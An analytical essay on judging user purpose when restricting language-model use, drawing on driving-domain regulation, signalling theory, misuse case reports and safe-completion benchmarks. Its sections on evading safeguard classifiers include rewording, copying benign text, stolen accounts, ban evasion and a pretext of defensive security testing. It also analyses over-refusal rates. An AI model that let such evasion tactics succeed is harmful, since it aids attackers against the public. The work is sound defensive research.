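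A user's purpose is hard to infer from a request because rewording the request takes almost no effort. If every change takes less effort than the answer is worth to the user, anyone can switch to any text that the classifier allows, so the designer can only allow everybody or refuse everybody. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, allowing everybody is 99.9 per cent accurate. That choice would score better than refusing everybody on Hardt and colleagues' measure, which counts both kinds of error equally, but it would stop no attacks.

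Their designer also aims only to classify people by the features they had before adapting. The apprentice and the burglar would have typed the same question about the lock even if no classifier existed, so even a perfect defence against gaming would treat them alike.

Some wording is hard for users to give up, however. In Hardt and colleagues' spam example, a sender who removes the link to malware loses most of the message's value. Similarly, the burglar can leave out the remark about the owners' holiday and still get his answer, but he has to ask about the lock somehow. A classifier that looks for content the harmful answer depends on should therefore stay effective for longer than one that looks for signs of a bad motive.

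### When malicious users copy benign ones

The worst case for a developer is a malicious user who writes exactly as benign users do. Suppose that a share c of malicious users start sending text drawn from the benign distribution, while the rest carry on as before. In the earlier notation, the new distribution of malicious text is:

P′(x | m) = (1 − c) P(x | m) + c P(x | b)

Subtracting P(x | b) from both sides gives:

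P′(x | m) − P(x | b) = (1 − c) [P(x | m) − P(x | b)]

The difference between the groups shrinks by the same factor for every text. The total variation distance, which limits how far any classifier's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate, therefore shrinks by that factor too:

TV′ = (1 − c) TV

The classifier catches 95 per cent of undisguised malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of benign ones. It flags disguised requests at the same 1 per cent rate as benign ones, so if a share c of malicious requests is disguised, it catches (1 − c) × 95 per cent + c × 1 per cent of all malicious requests. The last column below assumes, as before, that one request in 1,000 is malicious.

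| Share of malicious users who copy benign text | Malicious requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Half | 48% | 1% | 4.6% |
| Nine in ten | about 10% | 1% | 1.0% |

Honest users bear the same burden throughout, and the developer gets less and less protection in return.

The classifier flags 10,940 of a million requests at first and 10,470 after half of the malicious users have adapted. It would also flag 10,470 if half of the malicious users had given up and benign users had taken their place. The text of the requests would have the same distribution in both cases, so a developer who sees flags decline cannot tell from the wording whether the safeguard has deterred people or only led them to write differently.

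Retraining does not help detect perfect copies of benign messages, because their likelihood ratio is 1. It did help in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, where the spammer made only the changes needed to pass the filter rather than trying to reproduce legitimate email. The altered spam still had its own distribution, which the revised filter could learn. Real offenders probably fall between these two cases. They may also struggle to keep up a disguise, since someone who copies benign text in nine messages out of ten still sends one that may give them away.

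### What it costs to fake a signal

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a signal can stay informative even when everyone knows what it means. Employers can observe an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Counting effort as well as money, an amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education meets a threshold y* and 1 to everyone else.

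Education therefore raises pay by 1. The less productive workers skip it if their cost, y*, is more than 1, and the more productive workers get it if their cost, y*/2, is less than 1. Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though education makes no one more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

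Applied to a model with restricted access, a check on users separates the two kinds if:

honest user's cost < honest user's gain

malicious user's cost > malicious user's gain

Spence assumes that both groups gain the same amount, but a criminal may gain much more from using a language model than an honest user does. Suppose a check costs an honest tester $200 in time and an impostor $5,000 in forged papers. The check would deter an impostor who expects to make $3,000 with the model's help, but not a gang that expects to make $50,000. Stricter checks are also not always better. In Spence's example, raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the more productive workers spend more on education and has no effect on the others.

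By this test, the proxies from the preceding sections rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgement about how much effort or money a user would need to get around each one, since that is known for only a few.

| Proxy | Cost to an honest user | Cost to a malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | None | Almost none, unless the change gives up content they need |
| Conversation history | None, since it builds up through ordinary use | Time and patience |
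| Payment record | None beyond the normal fees | Months of fees or a stolen account, and a fresh start after each ban |
| Verified employment | Documents and waiting | False documents or a front company, and the risk of prosecution |

A phone number is one proxy that has a market price. Sellers offer phone verification for fake social media accounts from as little as 8 US cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025). The figure comes from a University of Cambridge index. The university's researchers found that verification is almost as cheap in the United States and Britain as in Russia, but expensive in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. The same check can therefore be weak in one country and fairly strong in another for reasons outside the developer's control.

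The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a malicious user has to fake the signal, but some malicious users' signals are genuine. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a freelance team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The team acquired those eight clean histories with no extra effort. In another of the company's cases, an extortionist claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the victims. An unskilled impostor would struggle to earn a record like that, but a skilled criminal can earn it as easily as an honest researcher. Professional credentials separate people mainly by ability, as education does in Spence's model, but the developer wants to separate them by purpose.

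Stolen accounts make adapting even easier. In the same set of extortion cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have looked to the provider like they came from an established customer.

### Offenders who do not adapt

In the models above, malicious users respond as well as they can, but many real ones do not. IT Brew (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of how people linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups tried to develop malware with ChatGPT. OpenAI's models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application", so at least some of these users had not disguised what they wanted. A safeguard that stops only such people still prevents some harm, especially if they lack the skill to manage without help.

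Others adapt with some success. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers, probably backed by the Chinese state, who told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity, banned the accounts and later built better classifiers. These published cases cannot show what share of offenders adapt, because a company can describe only those it has caught.

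Users who adapt may also have to accept a weaker model. Anthropic found that a researcher in an unsupported region had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. The company's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two of its weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The classifiers made it less useful to disguise the purpose of the work, though they did not reveal that purpose. This effect depends on which other models are available. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that offenders increasingly seem to use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work.

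Developers also adapt by retraining classifiers on the cases they uncover. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) gives this some theoretical support. It models a developer who does not know users' true features or how hard those features are to change, but learns over repeated rounds. Over time, the developer's average loss approaches that of the best fixed classifier, accounting for how users would have responded to that classifier. But if every fixed classifier does badly when users can reword requests at will, matching the best one is a low standard. The developer also has to find out after each round which users were malicious, and disguised users are the most likely to be missed.

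Another common reply is that an offender who gets past one check may fail the next. How much a second check helps depends on whether the same people defeat both. Suppose a developer has two checks, each of which catches 95 per cent of undisguised malicious requests and 1 per cent of disguised ones, and half of malicious requests are disguised against each. Each check alone then catches 48 per cent. Together they catch 73 per cent if the disguises are independent, but only 51 per cent if the same requests are disguised against both. False positives roughly double in either case. Two classifiers that read the same text are likely to have a combined catch rate closer to 51 per cent. A classifier combined with an employment check should do better, because learning to write like a defender does not help someone pass an employment check.

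### How long a claim about users lasts

The third premise is too strong if it covers every proxy. A proxy can stay reliable after users learn about it, as long as faking it isn't worthwhile for malicious users. The premise is nearly true when the proxy is a user's wording, but even then it applies only to users who bother to adapt.

A developer who wants to limit a model's operating domain by user purpose therefore has to say which users each claim covers. The false-positive rate is the most durable figure, because malicious users cannot change it by copying benign users. It holds until benign users change their work or how they write, and some will do so after a few refusals. A claim to catch most openly malicious requests can also remain true, but it covers fewer malicious users as more of them adapt.

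A claim to catch 95 per cent of all malicious requests describes the offenders who were present when somebody measured it. If a safety argument needs at least 80 per cent, the (1 − c) result shows how much adaptation it can tolerate:

95% − c × 94% ≥ 80%, so c ≤ 16%

Once more than about 16 per cent of malicious users copy benign text, the argument fails, and the developer cannot detect this from the request log. The developer would have to investigate users by other means, or give the claim an expiry date and test again with people who are trying to get past the classifier. How soon to retest is hard to say in general, but Anthropic's cases suggest that some offenders adapt quickly. One operator whose accounts the company banned in May 2026 regained access within days.

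Claims about costly proxies can last longer, and the developer can monitor some of the prices they depend on. But the gain from access matters as much as the price, and that gain rises as models improve. Having to pay $5,000 for a forgery deters someone who expects to make $3,000 from a crime with one model. If the next model makes the same crime worth $10,000, the price no longer deters them, even though the check has not changed.

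## Deciding at run time that a request is outside the domain

The system must use whatever evidence the developer has about purpose to decide on each request while the user waits. An automated car makes a comparable decision whenever it checks whether it is still inside its operating domain.

### How a car detects a domain exit

The car measures each monitored attribute and compares the reading with a threshold. The threshold has to be stricter than the limit in the specification, because readings contain errors and a driver needs time to take over:

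warning level = limit + measurement error + (rate of change × time needed to respond)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a motorway feature may drive in fog as long as visibility is at least 150 metres. Its sensors may overestimate visibility by 20 metres, the driver needs 10 seconds to take over, and visibility drops by 3 metres a second as the car enters a fog bank. The car should warn the driver when measured visibility falls to 150 + 20 + 30 = 200 metres. With this margin, the car gives up control in some fog it could have handled.

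Some attributes have no dedicated sensor. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general models that interpret images could recognise 232 features of a driving scene, from types of road marking to kinds of hail, using ten pictures of each. This test measured only recall, or how often a model recognised a feature that was there, so it covers missed warnings but not false ones. A second test, on street scenes, also measured precision.

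In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a similar check for AI agents. The agent's software estimates the state of its surroundings and determines whether they are inside the domain. It separately sets how much freedom the agent has inside the domain. In their example, a service robot has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is poorly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it below a set speed.

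Unlike a car on a motorway, a chatbot can pause for a few seconds without endangering anyone, so it doesn't need the last term of the formula to hand over safely. But a user can go from a harmless question to a dangerous one in a single message, whereas fog usually thickens over some distance.

### Unfamiliar inputs, forbidden content and harmful purposes

People may call a request "out of domain" because it is unlike anything the developer tested, because it asks for content that the policy forbids, or because the user wants the answer for a harmful purpose. Any of these can be true without the others.

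| Event | Available detector | Request that involves only this event |
|---|---|---|
| The input is unlike the tested data | Out-of-distribution detector | A recipe question in a dialect missing from the tests |
| The policy forbids the content | Safeguard classifier | A toxicologist's request for nerve agent instructions, for a report on arms control |
| The user has a harmful purpose | None that observes it directly, only proxies such as conversation history | An attacker's question about when a building is busiest |

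An out-of-distribution detector typically turns each input into a vector and measures how far it lies from the vectors of known examples. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such a detector recognises inputs that deviate from the training data but does not determine whether the system is inside its operating domain. It can still catch some malicious users, such as those who write a request in cipher to get past a classifier, but most harmful purposes don't require unusual language.

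The question in the table's last row has a real counterpart. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Mother Jones (2026), whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the alleged gunman had asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest. A student hoping to avoid the lunch queue might ask the same thing. If the accusation is true, the request was outside the domain only because of its purpose. Neither of the first two detectors would flag it, because the wording is familiar and no sensible policy would forbid the answer.

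Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can check everything, because some of the necessary information becomes available only later. Their first layer checks an agent's plan against the user's intent, the rules and ethical constraints before the agent observes its surroundings. A second layer checks the operating domain, and a third monitors the agent's movements. "Intent" here means the requested task, so the first layer checks whether the plan does what the user asked. The software also verifies that the user is authorised to give the instruction. A caregiver who sends a robot to check on three residents, hoping to learn who is asleep and easy to rob, would pass both checks. The position paper sketches this design but reports no experiment testing it.

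### When intervention is worth its cost

Since no detector establishes a harmful purpose with certainty, a developer has to weigh two kinds of mistake. Let q be the probability that a requester is malicious, given everything the developer knows. Intervening is worthwhile if

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a wrong block

or, rearranged,

cost of a miss / cost of a wrong block > (1 − q) / q

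In the earlier example with one malicious asker in 1,000, about 8.7 per cent of the flagged requests were malicious, so the right-hand side is 91.3 / 8.7, or about 10.5. Blocking a flagged request is therefore better than answering it only if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrong block.

The same classifier misses 50 malicious requests among the 989,060 it does not flag, or about one in 20,000. Blocking the unflagged requests as well is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 19,800 times as much harm as a wrong block. The table applies both figures to three subjects, with invented levels of harm and the same error rates and base rate for each.

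| Subject of the request | Cost of a miss, if a wrong block costs 1 | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a common door lock | 5 | Answer | Answer |
| Exploiting a flaw in server software | 500 | Block | Answer |
| Making a pathogen spread more easily | 1,000,000 | Block | Block |

In every row, a flagged request has an 8.7 per cent chance of being malicious, which justifies blocking the request about the pathogen but answering the one about the lock. The classifier does not change the decision in the first and last rows. For the pathogen, the developer is in effect restricting content, as Anthropic did for biology with Fable 5.

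The harm assigned to a miss should include only what the answer adds. If one malicious asker in 50 commits a burglary they couldn't have committed without the model, each miss adds a fiftieth of a burglary on average. Lock-picking has a low value in the table partly because videos and books already teach it.

A developer can argue about these harms in public, but q is harder to settle because it depends on the unknown base rate of malicious askers. If one asker in 100 were malicious, blocking flagged requests would be justified if a miss did slightly more harm than a wrong block. If only one in 10,000 were, a miss would have to do about 105 times as much harm as a wrong block. Across this range, the decision about the pathogen stays the same, but the decision about the lock changes. The rule is therefore clearest when the stakes are extreme, which is also when knowing the asker's purpose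 matters least.

The harm done by a mistaken intervention also depends on the type of intervention. Suppose that a miss does 1,000 units of harm and that each of the following steps would prevent all of it. A step becomes worthwhile once the probability that it is needed reaches the harm it does when mistaken, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of a miss.

| Step | Cost if the user is innocent | Worthwhile if the probability of malice exceeds |
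|---|---|---|
| Running a second, slower classifier | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Banning the account | 10 | 1% |
| Telling the police | 500 | 33% |

A ban prevents less in practice than in the table, because a banned user can open another account or use another company's model. Even so, given these figures, a company might reasonably ban someone on evidence it considers too weak to take to the police.

### When to check

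A system can check a request before the model answers, check the answer while the model writes it, look back over the whole conversation, or review everything the account has done. Checking later gives the system more evidence but leaves it less able to prevent harm.

| Check | Evidence it adds | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The request | The whole answer |
| During the answer | The text written so far | The rest of the answer |
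| Over the conversation | Earlier messages and replies | Later answers |
| Over the account | Other conversations and account records | Further use, and perhaps the act itself if someone alerts the police |

Checking the answer as it is generated helps when a vague request leads to a dangerous reply, because the classifier can judge the content directly. It would not have helped with the question about the student union, since the answer was as ordinary as the question. The earlier conversations were more revealing because, according to Mother Jones, the logs also contained suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens in court to people who attack schools. Many people who discuss such things are in distress or following the news, but fewer people bring up all of these topics than any one of them.

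OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same argument for checking over longer periods, since a message that seems harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern within or across conversations. The page says that automated tools, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, first scan for signs of misuse. Trained staff then assess what the tools flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because the tools may not fully capture intent. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal against bans. This order fits the cost rule, because the steps that do the most damage when mistaken come last.

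Human review takes time, so OpenAI has also started to let evidence from past conversations affect the next answer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the company's 30 October announcement that ChatGPT is to be more conservative with information someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of violence. Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious and a certain history is 50 times as common among malicious users as among others. A user with that history then has about a 4.8 per cent chance of being malicious, even if the next question reveals nothing about intent. If answering a malicious user does 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the model would answer most users but refuse this one.

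The same announcement contains limits that do not depend on the user's purpose. ChatGPT is to give less detail about past mass attacks whatever the user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI also plans stricter limits on weapons information for users it predicts to be under 18, which apply even if the question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). One possible defence is that teenagers seldom need practical details about weapons, so wrongly blocking a question does them little harm.

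Account-level checks miss conversations that the developer does not review. Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep OpenAI from seeing their conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source told the magazine that there is "probably no visibility" into a user who starts planning violence on one.

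### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged. Mother Jones reported that the user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. According to O'Leary (2026), a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, human reviewers considered whether the user had violated the usage policies and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a police referral.

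On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were two family members, five children and an educator. The ban became public about ten days later, in reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered a referral and decided against it.

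Who made that decision is in dispute. Mother Jones writes that staff debated the case and company leaders decided it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary says OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. The letter promises better detection of returning users, regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds, and a direct point of contact with Canadian police.

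In the months before the letter, OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria for referrals, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered it today.

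### Why one case does not give an error rate

The case does not prove that the old threshold was too high. British Columbia has sued OpenAI, and *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (the RCMP is Canada's federal police force). A call might have prevented it, but Mother Jones reports that police had gone to the attacker's home in 2023 after a fire, and at some point had confiscated guns there and later returned them. Those guns were not the ones used in the attack. The police therefore already knew of some warning signs, and it is hard to say what they would have done with another.

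Even if a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, judging the threshold also requires knowing how many accounts looked as alarming as this one in 2025. If there were 20, including this one, referring them all would have meant 19 police visits to people who were not about to attack anyone, which many would accept to save eight lives. If there were 20,000, it would have meant 19,999 such visits. The published facts are compatible with either figure, because the case came to public attention through the shooting, and nobody investigates a flagged account whose owner then does nothing.

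The case also doesn't show how often OpenAI misses attackers. Measuring that would require a count of all the attackers who used ChatGPT, including those whose accounts the automated system never flagged. The system flagged this account eight months in advance, so if there was a miss, it came at the referral stage.

OpenAI could have used many different criteria to catch this account, and the choice would have affected how many other people the police visited. Small differences between criteria matter at ChatGPT's scale. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so a detector with one false alarm per million queries would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day. A former FBI agent told the magazine that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police have failed to act properly on reports they received.

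Outsiders have little evidence to compare criteria. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has complained about this. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist has since published some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. These may help people judge how alarming this user was, but not how many others wrote similar things.

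Under the newer criteria, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the referrals were drawn from. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the total reflects better detection, a lower threshold or a greater number of violent users.

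Some referrals could not be judged by their outcomes either. OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. Because the police intervened, nobody will see what he would otherwise have done.

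OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not said which metrics the report will contain. To provide an estimate of how often the referral threshold fails, the report would have to include accounts that reviewers examined but did not refer, with a random sample of them followed long enough to learn whether their owners harmed anyone.

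## Refusals and limited answers compared with a vehicle's minimal risk condition

Detecting that a system may have left its operating domain is useful only if the system can then do something safer than continue. An automated car can stop, and the nearest equivalent for a chatbot is to refuse, although developers now have several gentler options. Each option has to be judged by its effect on everyone who asks, including honest users the system mistakes for dangerous ones.

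### How a car hands over or stops

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines the term as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a driver or an automated system brings a vehicle that cannot complete its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash. Possible reasons include a breakdown, departure from the operational design domain, and a driver who ignores a request to take over. SAE's wording, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), also covers a trip that "should not be continued". This addition matters for a language model, which can nearly always produce an answer, even when it shouldn't.

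The stop also supports the safety case. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the safety case can be limited to the operating domain only if the vehicle has ways of staying inside that domain.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives timings for lane-keeping systems. These may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic.

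| Time after the takeover request begins | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Alert the driver with a visual signal and with sound or vibration |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the request, with vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switch on the hazard lights and start to brake, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| At standstill | Switch the system off, keep the hazard lights on and stay put until somebody moves the car manually |

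At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the first ten seconds after it issues a takeover request to the driver. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 160 metres, so the car must drive safely for more than half a kilometre before it stops. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, it must therefore issue the request early enough to stop before getting there. If the weather suddenly turns bad, it issues the request as soon as it detects the change. After a severe failure, it may start braking immediately.

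The regulation also covers where the car should stop, which is the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances". A car that can change lanes by itself may be able to reach the hard shoulder, while other cars stop in their lane. Any system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself.

In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The resulting Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). This broader regulation is less prescriptive about stopping. According to proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements set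 when a vehicle needs to reach a safer condition but not how or where. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*).

### Six fallbacks for a language model

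A developer that suspects a request is outside the domain has at least six options.

| Fallback | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the request | An honest user gets no help |
| Clarifying question | The model asks about the purpose or circumstances first | A dishonest user can invent a reply |
| Limited answer | The model gives general information or help with a safer task | What remains may still be harmful |
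| Transfer | A less capable model answers | An honest user gets a worse answer |
| Human review | Staff examine the conversation | It usually comes after the answer |
| Suspension | The account loses access | The user can open another account or go elsewhere |

A user can fake the answer to a clarifying question as easily as any other stated reason, so the question works best when the answer changes what the model should say. If someone asks which medicines are dangerous together, the model can ask which ones the patient takes and then discuss only those. A poisoner would then learn less than he would from a general list, and an honest carer would lose little.

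Transferring a user to a weaker model is like lowering a car's speed limit in rain, because the service continues but can do less damage. Anthropic's revised classifier for Fable 5 cut biology transfers by about 85 per cent in testing, so by the company's later standard, that share of the earlier transfers was unnecessary. Some of the rest probably involved honest users too.

A suspension can be reversed, but the user loses access in the meantime. About one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in the first half of 2026, and some people with a good case will not have appealed. Suspension may also lead a harmful user to switch to another model rather than stop. Bianco writes that state-backed attackers banned from commercial models switched to models they ran themselves.

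### Safe completions

Limited answers are the fallback that a developer has described in the most detail. OpenAI calls its version safe completions and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its main example is a question about igniting a firework. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* points out that this question could come from someone preparing a holiday display, working on a school project or building explosives.

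OpenAI compared two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One was worded like an engineering exercise, and the other was a blunt request for instructions. The older model o3, which OpenAI had trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence. The second prompt mentions no harmful aim, although OpenAI labels it malicious, so o3 was apparently reacting to tone.

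When GPT-5 received the first prompt, it withheld the specific values. It referred the user to safety standards, licensed professionals and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. An honest display organiser who used the first wording would have got less from GPT-5 than from o3, but o3 would have given them nothing if they had used the blunt wording.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes two stages of training. In the first, OpenAI shows a model each prompt together with the relevant safety policy and records its reasoning and answer. It then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. The examples teach three response modes:

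- **Direct answer**, when the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion**, when the policy restricts the content without banning it. The model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail.
- **Refusal with redirection**, when the model cannot safely help even in part. It briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model tries out responses and receives a reward for each. One grading model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores compliance with the safety policy, s. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

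r = h × s

A response can help directly, by doing the requested task, or indirectly, by offering a useful alternative. The table gives invented scores for responses to a request for code that exploits a flaw in server software.

| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack code | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
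| Instructions for finding and patching affected servers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same instructions with a few risky details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A flat refusal gets a low reward even though it is perfectly safe, so the model learns to offer what it can. The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the scores. A slightly unsafe but more helpful answer can get a higher reward than a fully compliant one, unless the safety grader is strict about small violations.

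OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime, and it is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore allowed. The user's purpose still matters in one case, when they clearly state an intent to cause harm. The model should then refuse even high-level information that it would give to anyone else.

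### What OpenAI's tests found

For a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completions. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is more realistic but less controlled because those models differ in many other ways. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each, and other models graded the responses.

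A grading model also sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. It was given only the prompt, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tended to label some dual-use prompts malicious. The results are therefore grouped by apparent intent, so a novelist's question may be counted as malicious and a careful criminal's as benign.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious prompts. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point, on a four-point scale, for malicious ones. A safe answer to a malicious prompt can score higher without helping the user do harm, because a flat refusal scores 1, while a response that gives safety advice or suggests a suitable alternative scores 2 or 3. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9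 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The unsafe answers GPT-5 Thinking still gave were also less harmful than o3's. In a separate test with 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated graders. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing. They used their own idea of safety because they did not have OpenAI's policy.

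| | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness improved much more than safety did. This is decent evidence that a developer can replace many flat refusals without making answers more dangerous, at least as readers judge them. As with the classifier benchmarks, nobody checked what users did with the answers.

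### High-level answers and recast tasks

Safe completions are based on the assumption that a general answer is safer than a detailed one. *OpenSafeIntent* tested this and found that leaving out the steps is often not enough to make an answer safe.

The benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets of seven. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students validated them. Twenty models then answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. An answer's utility is its helpfulness, scored from 0 to 1, or 0 if the answer is unsafe.

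Average utility was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. A perfect score isn't realistic, because a malicious prompt often leaves little room for safe help. On dual-use prompts, the average was 0.48 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.63. Most of the loss on these prompts came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution. When a model's answers were safe on both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, their utility differed by only 0.04 on average.

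The researchers sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals made up only about 2 per cent.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer, recast task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

A high-level answer can be unsafe because it may still reveal which weakness to attack or why a method works. If someone asks how thieves defeat a type of door lock, even a brief explanation may name the weak part. A recast answer could instead explain in detail how to choose a lock that resists the attack. Consistent with this account, models stayed safe across all three versions of a task more often when the task called for a plan or procedure than when it called for an explanation or troubleshooting, perhaps because step-by-step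 instructions are more obviously risky.

The models chose how to answer each request, and they may have recast the ones that had an obvious safe alternative and given high-level answers to the harder ones. The rates therefore don't show that recasting a given request would cut its risk from 58 to 19 per cent. The models' choices could also explain why high-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones. A fairer test would make each model answer the same prompt in all three ways.

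The grading adds some uncertainty too. When people checked a sample of answers to dual-use prompts, the automated grader's harm scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. The people differed from one another by 0.56. The grader's error is large for comparing two similar models, but it is probably too small to explain a gap as wide as the one between recast and high-level answers.

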